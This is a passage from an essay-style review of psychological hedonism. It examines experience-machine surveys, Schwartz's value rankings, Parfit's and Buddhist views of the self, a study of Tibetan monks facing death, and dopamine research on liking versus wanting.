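2. People who understand the offer expect life in the machine to be more pleasant than their own.
3. Some of these people would refuse it.
4. So some people ultimately want something besides their own pleasure.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone, so the argument against it can succeed even if most people would plug into Nozick's experience machine. Nozick's conditions also rule out the hedonist's usual explanations for refusing. A man who plugs in won't feel guilty about deserting reality or disappointed that his poem is an illusion, because he won't know that he has plugged in.

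Nozick thought people would refuse the machine because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person. He wrote that someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty. But these are mostly desires about oneself. A novelist who turns down the machine because she wants to really write a masterpiece may be entirely self-centred. Refusing the machine is therefore evidence against the idea that people want only pleasure, but by itself it is weak evidence against the wider kind of egoism.

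### Who refuses, and why

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or leave. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really rich artists in Monaco. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom saw one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's. In another, the students decided for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there.

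| Scenario | Researcher | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's machine | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| Whether to leave, real life unknown | De Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Whether to leave for prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Whether to leave for wealth in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Whether Boris should live in the machine | Weijers | 77 | 45% |

If people valued contact with reality above pleasure, and nothing else affected their answers, about as many should leave the machine as refuse to enter it. De Brigard explained the gap by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The fairer comparison for the 84 per cent is with the 54 per cent who knew nothing about their real lives. Some accounts exaggerate the gap by using the 13 per cent instead, but that group would have had to leave for a prison cell. In another version,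 De Brigard stressed that real life would be quite unlike the life people knew, and 59 per cent stayed. Basil Smith put a similar question to a broader sample in two countries, and 71 per cent stayed.

These figures allow a crude estimate of how much familiarity matters. Suppose r per cent of people would choose reality if neither life were familiar, and familiarity moves another s per cent towards whichever life they already have. Then r + s = 84 in Nozick's scenario and r − s = 54 in De Brigard's, so r is 69 and s is 15. Using Smith's result instead, in which only 29 per cent chose to leave, r is about 57 and s about 27. Familiarity would then account for between about a sixth and a third of the refusals. But the samples differ, and De Brigard did not tell people in the neutral version that the machine was the more pleasant option. If leaving had meant giving up a good deal of pleasure,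 r would presumably have been lower. The students' division over Boris also suggests this, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, deny that a large majority prefers reality once the scenario is free of distortions.

The Boris scenario is a better test of views about well-being than of psychological hedonism, since people may recommend something to a stranger that they don't want for themselves. Weijers tested two versions in 2011. When Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, 60 per cent of 124 students thought he should connect, compared with 48 per cent of 93 students when he had not. Removing the status quo made a difference of only 12 percentage points, which could just about be chance. The 48 per cent is still three times the share who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Much of that difference may come from deciding for someone else, although the wording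 also differed.

Even a large status quo effect would give little support to psychological hedonism. Someone who turns down a lifetime of bliss because they like things as they are is not choosing the most pleasant life. The hedonist has to say that this person wants only pleasure but is mistaken about how to get it. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible distortion, which could lead people to refuse because they don't quite believe the promise of bliss. This explanation helps the hedonist more because it challenges the second premise.

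In De Brigard's scenario, leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. According to *Experience machine experiments*, a talk by Weijers, Smith thinks that people may be trying to keep their existing relationships, and that this may be perfectly rational. Weijers agrees that the status quo bias may therefore look considerably larger than it is. If Smith is right, attachment to particular people decides many of the answers, rather than pleasure or reality as such.

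The reasons people gave are a more serious problem for the argument. Of the students who refused Nozick's offer, 34 per cent rejected one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 per cent seemed to Weijers to have imagined things Nozick had not described, though the Internet Encyclopedia calls it unfair to count people who found the machine "unnatural". A further 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonist's reason, and 12 per cent gave no informative reason. If these groups do not overlap, about a third of the refusals remain. That would be far too few to support the claim that nearly everyone prefers reality, but one sincere and well-informed refusal is enough to refute a theory about everybody.

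Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality over the experience machine misread or resisted the scenario, compared with 39 per cent of other people. One philosopher wrote that she could not ignore her husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such answers as failures of imagination, because the question was about the respondent's own well-being and the family could have machines of their own. Her husband and son are more relevant to the question of what she wants, since she could have plugged in, forgotten them and enjoyed perfect copies of them, and she did not want to. Experiments on altruism test concern for others more directly and don't rely on an imaginary machine.

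The hedonist can still appeal to how people feel when they make the choice. The thought of climbing into the machine is unpleasant, and people put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be better off for it. But the bliss in the machine would begin within minutes and last for life, so it would take extraordinary impatience for a moment's dread to outweigh it. A better reply is that people respond to present feelings and do not calculate future ones. This keeps the view that pleasant and unpleasant thoughts move people to act, but gives up the view that future pleasure is their goal. Matthew Silverstein went further in 2000, arguing that pleasure shapes every desire, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. That is a claim about what causes desires, so, like the argument from learning, it does not show that pleasure is what people ultimately want.

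In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive. Many people may therefore have refused the machine because they object to losing the real world, or they may have been put off by the strangeness of tanks and electrodes. Nearly half still refused the pill, perhaps because they want their feelings to suit their circumstances.

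Other philosophers have tried to remove the choice of whether to plug in. Roger Crisp asked readers to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. When Richard Rowland put a similar comparison to people in 2017, more than 90 per cent thought a stranger should choose the real life. But they couldn't answer that the two were equally good, and the stranger would lose no pleasure by choosing the real life, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism had a reason to pick it. The result would be stronger evidence against hedonism if the real life had been less pleasant, as it was in Nozick's version.

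### Yudkowsky on happiness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) that happiness is one of many things people value for their own sake, and that there is no reason to expect the others to reduce to it. The futurist Gregory Stock had predicted pills that would reproduce the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky told him that he wouldn't take them. He wants people to be happy, but he also wants them to make real discoveries and love real people. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same year, he gave an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could not have worked out how to achieve the single goal of leaving descendants, so natural selection gave them many separate desires that had tended to result in descendants.

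Yudkowsky admits that a discovery seems to have its full value only if somebody enjoys it. A hedonist may seize on this and say that the joy was doing all the work. But suppose that the value of a discovery were something like

value = (how real the discovery is) × (how much joy it brings).

If value required both a discovery and joy in it, a discovery that nobody enjoyed would be worth nothing, and so would a pill that produced joy without a discovery. Yudkowsky does not give a formula, and his phrase "full value" leaves room for a joyless discovery to be worth something. The example still shows that a hedonist can't infer "only pleasure is worth anything" from "nothing is worth much without pleasure".

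The hedonist's better reply is that Yudkowsky dislikes picturing himself as a deluded scientist and wrongly concludes that he wants something other than good feelings, when he would be delighted once he had taken the pill. No doubt he would, but what people would be glad of after a change in their minds is poor evidence of what they want now. A pill that made parents stop caring about their children might leave the parents contented too, and few parents would want it. A stronger objection is that Yudkowsky's report about an imaginary pill may be wrong, since people often misdescribe their own motives and he had never had to make the choice.

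### Ten values on a circle

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz has asked very large numbers of people what they value. He defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations, and sorts them into ten types. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports how people in 13 countries rated the importance of each type as a guide in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).

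| Value | What it aims at | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and nature | 4.42 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 |
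| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | 2.35 |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values usually go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement, which he groups as self-enhancement, lie opposite benevolence and universalism, which he groups as self-transcendence. Self-direction and stimulation, grouped as openness to change, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism falls between achievement and stimulation. The European Social Survey (2023), which uses a questionnaire based on the theory, gives the example of churchgoing, which may serve tradition and conformity but work against hedonism and stimulation. The circle describes which values people tend to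 hold together, so a person can still care about opposing values and have to choose between them on a particular day.

Each of the 13 samples was representative, or nearly so, of a country or region. Schwartz and Bardi compared them with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence came first, hedonism seventh and power last in all three groups, but Black African teachers and students put conformity first, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Countries also differed more on hedonism than on most other values. American students placed it third, with a mean of 4.52, just behind achievement.

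Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a refined questionnaire that divides the circle into 19 narrower values. They used answers from 53,472 people and 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the great majority of groups. This is evidence that people in many places distinguish the values from one another, which is separate from how highly they rank each one.

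People may say that they value kindness more than pleasure because it sounds better. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings predict behaviour, including how people vote, what they buy and which branch of medicine they choose. They also cite studies in Finland and Israel in which people who were keen to make a good impression did not generally rate values as more important. That is a fair answer to the charge of lip service, but Schwartz and Bardi's own explanation of the ranking is that societies teach the values that help groups to cooperate, and have little reason to encourage people to enjoy themselves. If so, the ranking partly reflects what people have learned to approve of, and they may sincerely approve of benevolence while pursuing pleasure much more often than they would say.

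The questionnaire also measures something narrower than the pleasure in Bentham's theory. Its hedonism score comes from two items, "pleasure" and "enjoying life", and Schwartz defines the value partly as sensuous gratification. Bentham would have included the pleasure of helping a friend and the pain of a bad conscience. A high rating doesn't show whether a desire is ultimate or instrumental. A woman who gives loyalty a 7 and pleasure a 3 may care about her friends for their own sakes, or she may be loyal because she knows she would be miserable if she let them down.

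## The view that neither the self nor a person's values are fixed

Both explanations of this woman's ratings assume that there is a fact about what she ultimately wants, and that she remains the same person over time. Some writers reject one or both assumptions. If people have no stable set of values, there may be no answer to whether their values all come down to pleasure. If no self lasts through a life, it is unclear whose pleasure a selfish person is pursuing.

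### Values as descriptions

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of how people behave rather than objects in the brain. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which we can count as one mountain or three depending on how closely we look. A program written to maximise some quantity has that goal regardless of who observes it, but a person contains no code that specifies a goal. Turchin accepts that people make definite statements about what they prefer, but he doubts that a deeper level of true values produces those statements.

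Turchin's evidence comes mostly from social psychology. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to give a talk, and on the way each student passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10 per cent of the students in a hurry stopped for him, compared with 63 per cent of those with time to spare. Turchin cites Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's estimate that the correlation between a person's traits or past conduct and what they do in a new situation is at most about 0.3. He also relies on the Stanford Prison Experiment, which is poor evidence because the experimenters encouraged the guards to be harsh.

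Behaviour can also hide what people want. Someone who longs equally for cake and to lose weight may do nothing, and an observer would see neither desire. Asking people does not always help. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, mention an experiment in which people explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. They also repeat an example of clear but inconsistent preferences from Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, in which a man does not want to live beyond a hundred but will want, every year, to live until the next.

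Turchin thinks a person's identity is more stable than their values. Tolstoy felt that he had been the same person since he was five, though he can hardly have wanted the same things. Turchin therefore pictures a person as a vessel in which desires appear and disappear, and the strongest desire at the time determines what happens. He also thinks that most of these desires are about the person who has them, which is one reason he doubts that anyone could simply copy them into a machine. Someone who values good food, he says, values eating it. This doesn't always hold, since a parent can value a meal that only the child will eat. Turchin's view threatens the claim that all values come down to something fixed, such as pleasure, but it keeps a self for them to centre on.

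### A mind without a common currency

One reader objected that anyone who weighs two ultimate values against each other must be using a shared scale, and that whatever the scale measures is what they really want. The objection is close to Cabanac's argument from a common currency. Kaj Sotala, who has written about how the mind's parts interact, replied by describing a very simple mind.

| Circumstances | What the mind wants |
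|---|---|
| Normal | To play games |
| Low blood sugar | To eat |
| Danger | To run away |
| Danger and low blood sugar | To freeze |

This mind never does two things at once and never compares the value of eating with the value of playing. Evolution may have favoured these rules because they usually kept animals alive, but the mind itself does not aim at survival. Sotala thinks conflicts within a person are often settled as in a government, where the voting system and parliamentary customs help decide who wins, without appeal to a higher value that all sides share.

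Sotala's example shows that having to choose between options doesn't require a common scale for comparing them. An observer could still write a utility function for this mind, by giving food a higher number than games whenever blood sugar is low, but the numbers would only describe how the mind switches between the two.

If human minds were made of on-off rules, people's behaviour should change abruptly. But the men whom Cabanac paid to sit against a wall held out a little longer for each rise in pay, which looks more like weighing. Turchin and Denkenberger also quote Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 summary of more than a dozen studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum tracked the value of different goods on one scale. People therefore probably use a common scale for some choices, but it need not be a scale of pleasure or settle every conflict. For example,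 someone who smells smoke in the night may start running without weighing anything.

### Whether a good description is enough

A preference can be real without any single neuron encoding it, just as a room has a temperature although no single molecule does. Turchin's failure to find values at a particular place in the brain is therefore only weak evidence against their being real. It matters more whether describing people in terms of values predicts what they do.

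A correlation of 0.3 sounds hopeless, but it is less damaging than it looks. Suppose that people's kindness on any one occasion correlates 0.3 with their kindness on any other. Their average kindness over k occasions will then correlate with their average over k other occasions by

r = 0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1)),

which comes to 0.81 when k is 10. Someone who has worked with two people for years may know which of them will be kinder over the next year, and still have little idea whether either will stop for a stranger on Tuesday.

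Turchin grants that a manufacturer who can predict 80 per cent of choices between red and green T-shirts knows as much about values as he needs to, but he is more worried about choices unlike any that people have faced, such as whether to preserve a little suffering to avoid eternal boredom. Such questions may be impossible to answer from a summary of past behaviour, and they may have no answer at all. Whether to enter the experience machine is a choice of this kind, which may be one reason people's answers varied so much with the wording.

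A person might be described as wanting pleasure or as wanting her friends to do well. The better description is the one that predicts what she does when she can't have both, though for some people and some choices there may be no clear answer.

### Persons as series of connected states

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that the self is less solid than people suppose. He defended reductionism, the view that a person's existence over time consists only of physical and psychological continuity. A woman of seventy is the same person she was at thirty because an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character traits links the two. No soul or other further fact makes her the same. The links come in degrees, so she may be closely connected to herself last year and only loosely to herself at twenty. On this view, Tolstoy's feeling of sameness is one more state in the chain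 and does not reveal anything beneath it.

In Parfit's best-known argument, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body. Two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people. But it seems wrong to say that he has died, since he would have survived if just one half had been transplanted successfully. Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about psychological connection, which both survivors have to the original man, and that identity in itself is not what matters.

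Derek Parfit found it a relief to change his mind about the self. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) quotes his description of having felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel, moving faster every year towards the darkness at its end. When his view changed, the walls disappeared. He still saw a difference between his life and other people's, but it was smaller, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs.

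Buddhist philosophers denied the self long before Parfit. One early text compares a person to a chariot, which is nothing more than its wheels, axle and other parts. On this view, "person" is a convenient name for a changing collection of bodily and mental events. *On the effectiveness of Buddhist view of life and death* describes the doctrine that attachment to a permanent self is the root of suffering and makes people dread dying. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva drew a moral conclusion. People try to prevent their own future pain, although it does not hurt them now, so he asked why they should treat other people's pain differently when it does not hurt them now either.

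*From Self to Nonself* proposes that a person attached to the self lives by the hedonic principle, while a person who sees that the self is an illusion stops chasing pleasure and becomes more lastingly happy. If the theory is right, psychological hedonism describes a condition that people can leave. A hedonist might answer that people follow the Buddhist path because they expect it to make them happier.

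### Whether self-concern loses its basis

The argument that self-concern is unjustified runs as follows.

1. People are justified in caring specially about a future person only if some deep fact makes that person them.
2. There is no such fact, only connections that come in degrees and usually weaken with time.
3. So special concern for one's own future has no justification, or only as much as those connections provide.

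The first step builds on a common thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* says that my special concern for some future person seems justified only if he will be me. Parfit thought both versions of the conclusion could be defended. In the milder version, a person multiplies a benefit t years away by c(t), the strength of their connection to whoever will receive it. If c(20) is 0.3, a man of fifty has three-tenths as much special reason to look after himself at seventy as to look after himself today.

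This weakens prudence as well as selfishness. A smoker who feels little connection to the old man he will become gains an excuse to go on smoking. He has no reason to care more about other people unless he adds a further premise, such as Śāntideva's, that pain matters equally whoever has it. The argument also has very little bearing on the present, since a man with toothache wants it to stop now, whatever he believes about himself in twenty years.

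Sidgwick had raised this problem in *The Methods of Ethics*, where he asked why he should care more about his own future feelings than about other people's. He still held that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental, and that each person is therefore concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way they are not concerned with anyone else's. Many people rely on a similar idea when they object to imposing a loss on one person to benefit another. The person who suffers the loss does not get the benefit, as they would from a painful visit to the dentist.

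A reductionist can reply that this distinction is real but not deep. That reply concedes a good deal, because a difference of degree can still be very large. In the morning, the parent at the sickbed remembers the whole night and carries out plans made during it, but has no memory of how the fever felt. Nearly all of that difference remains even if there is no soul.

Mark Johnston objected to inferring from reductionism that identity does not matter. He argued that even if identity consists of certain continuities, it may matter more than they do separately. Otherwise nothing would matter, since everything physical consists of particles that have no importance in themselves. Parfit answered that the relation between identity and the continuities is conceptual. Once we know all the continuities, calling the later person the same person only redescribes them, whereas facts about people do not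 merely redescribe facts about particles. Wilkinson reports a reply from Patrick Hummel, who doubts that redescribing the facts could make death any less bad.

Other philosophers defend partiality directly. Adams (1989) rejects Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics, including the practical conclusions Parfit drew from reductionism. Bernard Williams thought that if a man could save either his wife or a stranger, and first checked whether morality allowed him to prefer his wife, he would have had "one thought too many". Love consists partly in caring about a particular person more than about others who are just as deserving.

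Defenders of partiality can add that the argument against self-concern proves more than its supporters want. If a parent's special concern for himself has no basis because he is only a series of connected states, then his special concern for his daughter has no basis either. Wilkinson finds this difficulty in Parfit's consolation for grief, which loosens people's attachment to those they love. Most parents would not think that losing this attachment corrected a mistake.

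### Tibetan monks and the fear of death

Parfit and the Buddhists also predict that people who stop believing in a lasting self will fear death less and favour themselves less. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this on Tibetan monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Buddhists from Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were mostly Christian or non-religious. They asked 520 people about the self and 1,585 about death, and also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer.

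People rated how closely they would resemble their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also said how strongly they agreed that they had a core self that never changes, and how much they would fear the destruction of the self if they were to die in a year.

Another 10 questions, answered by 1,181 people, were about giving up six months of life for someone else. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and that a single dose of medicine would give them six more. If they did not take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. The extra time the stranger would live ranged from a month or less in one question to more than five years in another.

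| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Kept the medicine every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
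| Non-religious Americans | as above | as above | 3.33 | 31% |

The monks and nuns denied the self more firmly than anyone else, and all of them rated their connection to themselves in five years at zero. Ninety-five per cent said that the absence of a lasting self helped them to face death. Yet they feared the self's destruction far more than any other group did, with a mean score of 5.74, compared with the 2.23 that the scholars had recommended. On the whole scale, which also covers fears such as leaving one's family behind, they were no more afraid than most other groups.

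Their answers about the medicine imply a very strong selfhood bias. If each month of life counts equally, anyone who keeps six months for themselves when a stranger would gain more than sixty has a w above 10. Most of the monks and nuns may have an even higher w, because the questions did not test larger trade-offs.

These results do not show that the doctrine made anyone more frightened or less generous. The monks and nuns were not randomly assigned to monastic life, and people who already fear death may be drawn to it. They may also have answered more honestly than the other participants, or thought that their lives would do more good than a stranger's. Wilkinson suggests that regular meditation on dying might sustain the fear, and *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study, describes Tibetan Buddhists as fearing death because they understand it intimately. Earlier experiments with other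 populations had suggested the opposite. Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols found in 2013 that people who expected to change more over time gave more to charity.

Nichols and colleagues think that the monks and nuns sincerely held the doctrine but still felt that they were the people in their own memories. Buddhist philosophers distinguish the belief in a self, which reflection can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. The researchers add that the doctrine may have undermined the hope of surviving death but not the sense of being one person in this life, so that death threatened the only self these people felt they had. This is plausible, but the monks and nuns reported as much belief in an afterlife as the other religious groups did. For the explanation to hold, they would have to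 believe in rebirth without feeling that they would be the ones reborn.

Research on meditators gives some support to the distinction between holding the doctrine and absorbing it. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) measured magnetic signals from the brains of 38 meditators as they saw their own face or a stranger's along with words about death. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* explains that the brain normally reacts about a quarter of a second after an unexpected picture, but that in earlier participants this reaction disappeared when their own face appeared with a word about death. The researchers took this to mean that the brain treats death as something that happens to other people. The meditators' responses instead indicated acceptance of death.

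A brief brain response is weak evidence about a person's attitude towards dying, and weaker evidence about generosity, which the task does not measure. Some meditators may also be calm about death for a reason unrelated to denying the self. In interviews with 45 experienced practitioners, *Advanced Meditators' meaning, sense, and emotions related to the end of life* found that the most common view, held by 40 per cent, was that consciousness continues after death.

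The monk study is therefore good evidence that people can sincerely deny for years that the self exists and still care about themselves as much as anyone. It doesn't show whether a deeper change, of the kind long meditation is supposed to bring, would make them care less.

### When self-concern is an error

"Bias" here means a tendency, as when a coin is biased towards heads. Selfhood bias need not be a mistake, though it sometimes rests on one.

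Suppose that two people each keep the medicine unless the stranger would gain more than five times as much. Anna knows exactly what the extra months would be worth to her and to the stranger, and cares five times as much about her own. Ben wants to count both equally, but he imagines his own death so vividly that he overestimates his loss by a factor of five. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a general result of this kind by Armstrong, who proved that we cannot infer what someone wants from their behaviour without an assumption about how well they pursue it. If somebody corrects Ben's estimate, he will give the medicine away more readily and Anna will not, so only Ben's extra weight was an error of fact.

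Beliefs about the self can be mistaken in the same way. If a man favours his own future only because he believes that an unchanging soul will make him the same person then, and there is no such soul, his self-concern rests on an error. But the monks and nuns remained self-concerned after they stopped believing in such a soul, which suggests that self-concern rarely depends on that belief.

People can also fall short of a standard that they accept. A husband who thinks that housework should be shared equally, but always leaves the washing-up to his wife, is wrong by his own standard. Similarly, people with what Parfit called a "bias towards the near" put off an ordeal although they know that the delay will make it worse, which Parfit (1995) argued in an interview is a reason not to put it off. The person who postpones the ordeal is the one who suffers the extra pain, whereas when Anna keeps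 the medicine, somebody else suffers, who may call her unfair but can't accuse her of miscalculating.

A strict utilitarian would say that Anna is still wrong, because any w above 1 is a moral mistake. Without that ethical claim, extra weight counts as one of a person's values if they keep it after learning the facts and seriously considering the other person's side. By this standard, Anna's selfhood bias need not be an error, but the monks and nuns who kept the medicine every time were at odds with a teaching they accepted.

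## Whether pleasure is what drives wanting

Anna gives extra weight to her own six months, but that doesn't tell us whether she wants them for the pleasure they will bring or simply to finish a book or see a grandchild born. Neuroscience can help answer this question because researchers can record and alter the brain processes that make an animal pursue something, and can look separately for signs that the animal enjoys it. If pleasure drives wanting, the two should rise and fall together.

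### How reward changes what an animal pursues

Suppose that a light comes on and a drop of juice follows. An animal that has never seen the light expects nothing from it, so the juice is better than expected, and the animal raises its estimate of what the light is worth. Once it expects exactly the juice it gets, it has nothing more to learn. The gap between what happens and what the animal predicted is the prediction error. In temporal difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, the error is

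δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward received, V(now) is the total reward that the learner predicts from its present state onwards, and V(next) is the same prediction for the state that follows. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its old prediction by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

new V(now) = old V(now) + αδ.

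If the juice is worth 1, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the values change as follows. Nothing follows the juice, so V(next) is 0. On the first trial, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. The light also produces an error if nothing announces it, because the learner's prediction jumps from 0 to the light's current value when it comes on.

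| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

With practice, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to come, the error is negative and the light loses value.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. A monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training they fired in response to the light and no longer reacted to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate just when the juice should have arrived,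 more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

These recordings fit poorly with dopamine's popular reputation as the brain's pleasure chemical. A monkey presumably still enjoys juice it has learned to expect, even though its dopamine neurons no longer fire in a burst when the juice arrives. The equation does not mention pleasure either. Schultz and his co-authors define reward as the positive value a creature gives to something, shown by what it approaches and works for. A hedonist can suppose that r is felt pleasure, but it could equally be an unfelt signal from the tongue or the gut.

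### How well the dopamine account has held up

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the basic finding as probably among the most replicated in neuroscience. It has also passed a causal test. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. Psychologists call this blocking. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in a blocking experiment, the rats did learn about the added cue.

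But the equation doesn't explain everything dopamine does. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when there should be no error. The equation still fits if we assume that value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. Some dopamine neurons also react when one reward replaces another of the same size, and dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain often behave quite differently. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the standard account substantially or abandon it.

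Researchers dispute even the update rule. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone came before sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 trials to learn this, and mice that waited 600 seconds needed about nine, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. The standard model lets the modeller choose α freely, and nothing in it makes α grow in proportion to the wait. Burke and colleagues suggest that each reward triggers a backward search for what came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends this idea against a rival group's experiment, which seemed to favour forward-looking prediction.

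Learning without any reward matters more for hedonism. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used a task in which rats first learn that one neutral cue comes before another, and later that the second comes before a reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the reward. In the final test, it also reflected a value that the rats had to infer by combining the two lessons. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a dopamine signal about actions that does not depend on value.

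Mill's miser supposedly wants money because it has been associated with pleasure. Rats in the two-cue task respond to a cue that has never been paired with a reward, because they can infer that it leads to one. A hedonist can fairly reply that the chain of cues still ends in a reward. However, explaining these results doesn't require assuming that dopamine is pleasure, and the rival accounts don't assume it either.

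### Liking and wanting

The psychologist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career separating liking from wanting, which are easy to treat as one thing because people usually want what they enjoy. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into liking (the pleasure taken in a thing), wanting (the pull to get it), and learning about what predicts it.

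Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge watches how they react to tastes. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies react in similar ways. These reactions are a better measure of liking than choice is, because the rat doesn't have to pursue anything to make them. It is a further assumption, though a reasonable one, that the rat feels pleasure when it reacts to something sweet.

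Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, studied rats after a toxin had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But they licked their lips as much as ever when sugar solution reached their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had made them ill. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, a quality they called incentive salience, but that it does not produce the pleasure of rewards and that some learning about rewards happens without it. Steinberg's experiment shows that dopamine can cause learning, which is compatible with this conclusion.

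If these rats did feel pleasure, then liking a thing is not enough to make an animal go after it. Hedonists can accept this, since pleasure could drive wanting but need something else to be present as well. Cases of wanting without liking are harder for them to explain.

The most striking human examples come from electrical stimulation of the brain. In the early 1970s the American psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man, known as patient B-19, a button that stimulated his own brain. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. In the 1980s doctors described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Berridge suspects that the stimulation produced much more wanting than pleasure, since neither patient seems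 to have described enough pleasure to explain their behaviour. But these cases are at most suggestive. B-19 did report pleasure, along with sexual arousal and an urge to continue, and the woman reported erotic sensations mixed with anxiety. Heath's experiment was also part of an attempt to change B-19's homosexuality, so B-19 may not have answered candidly.

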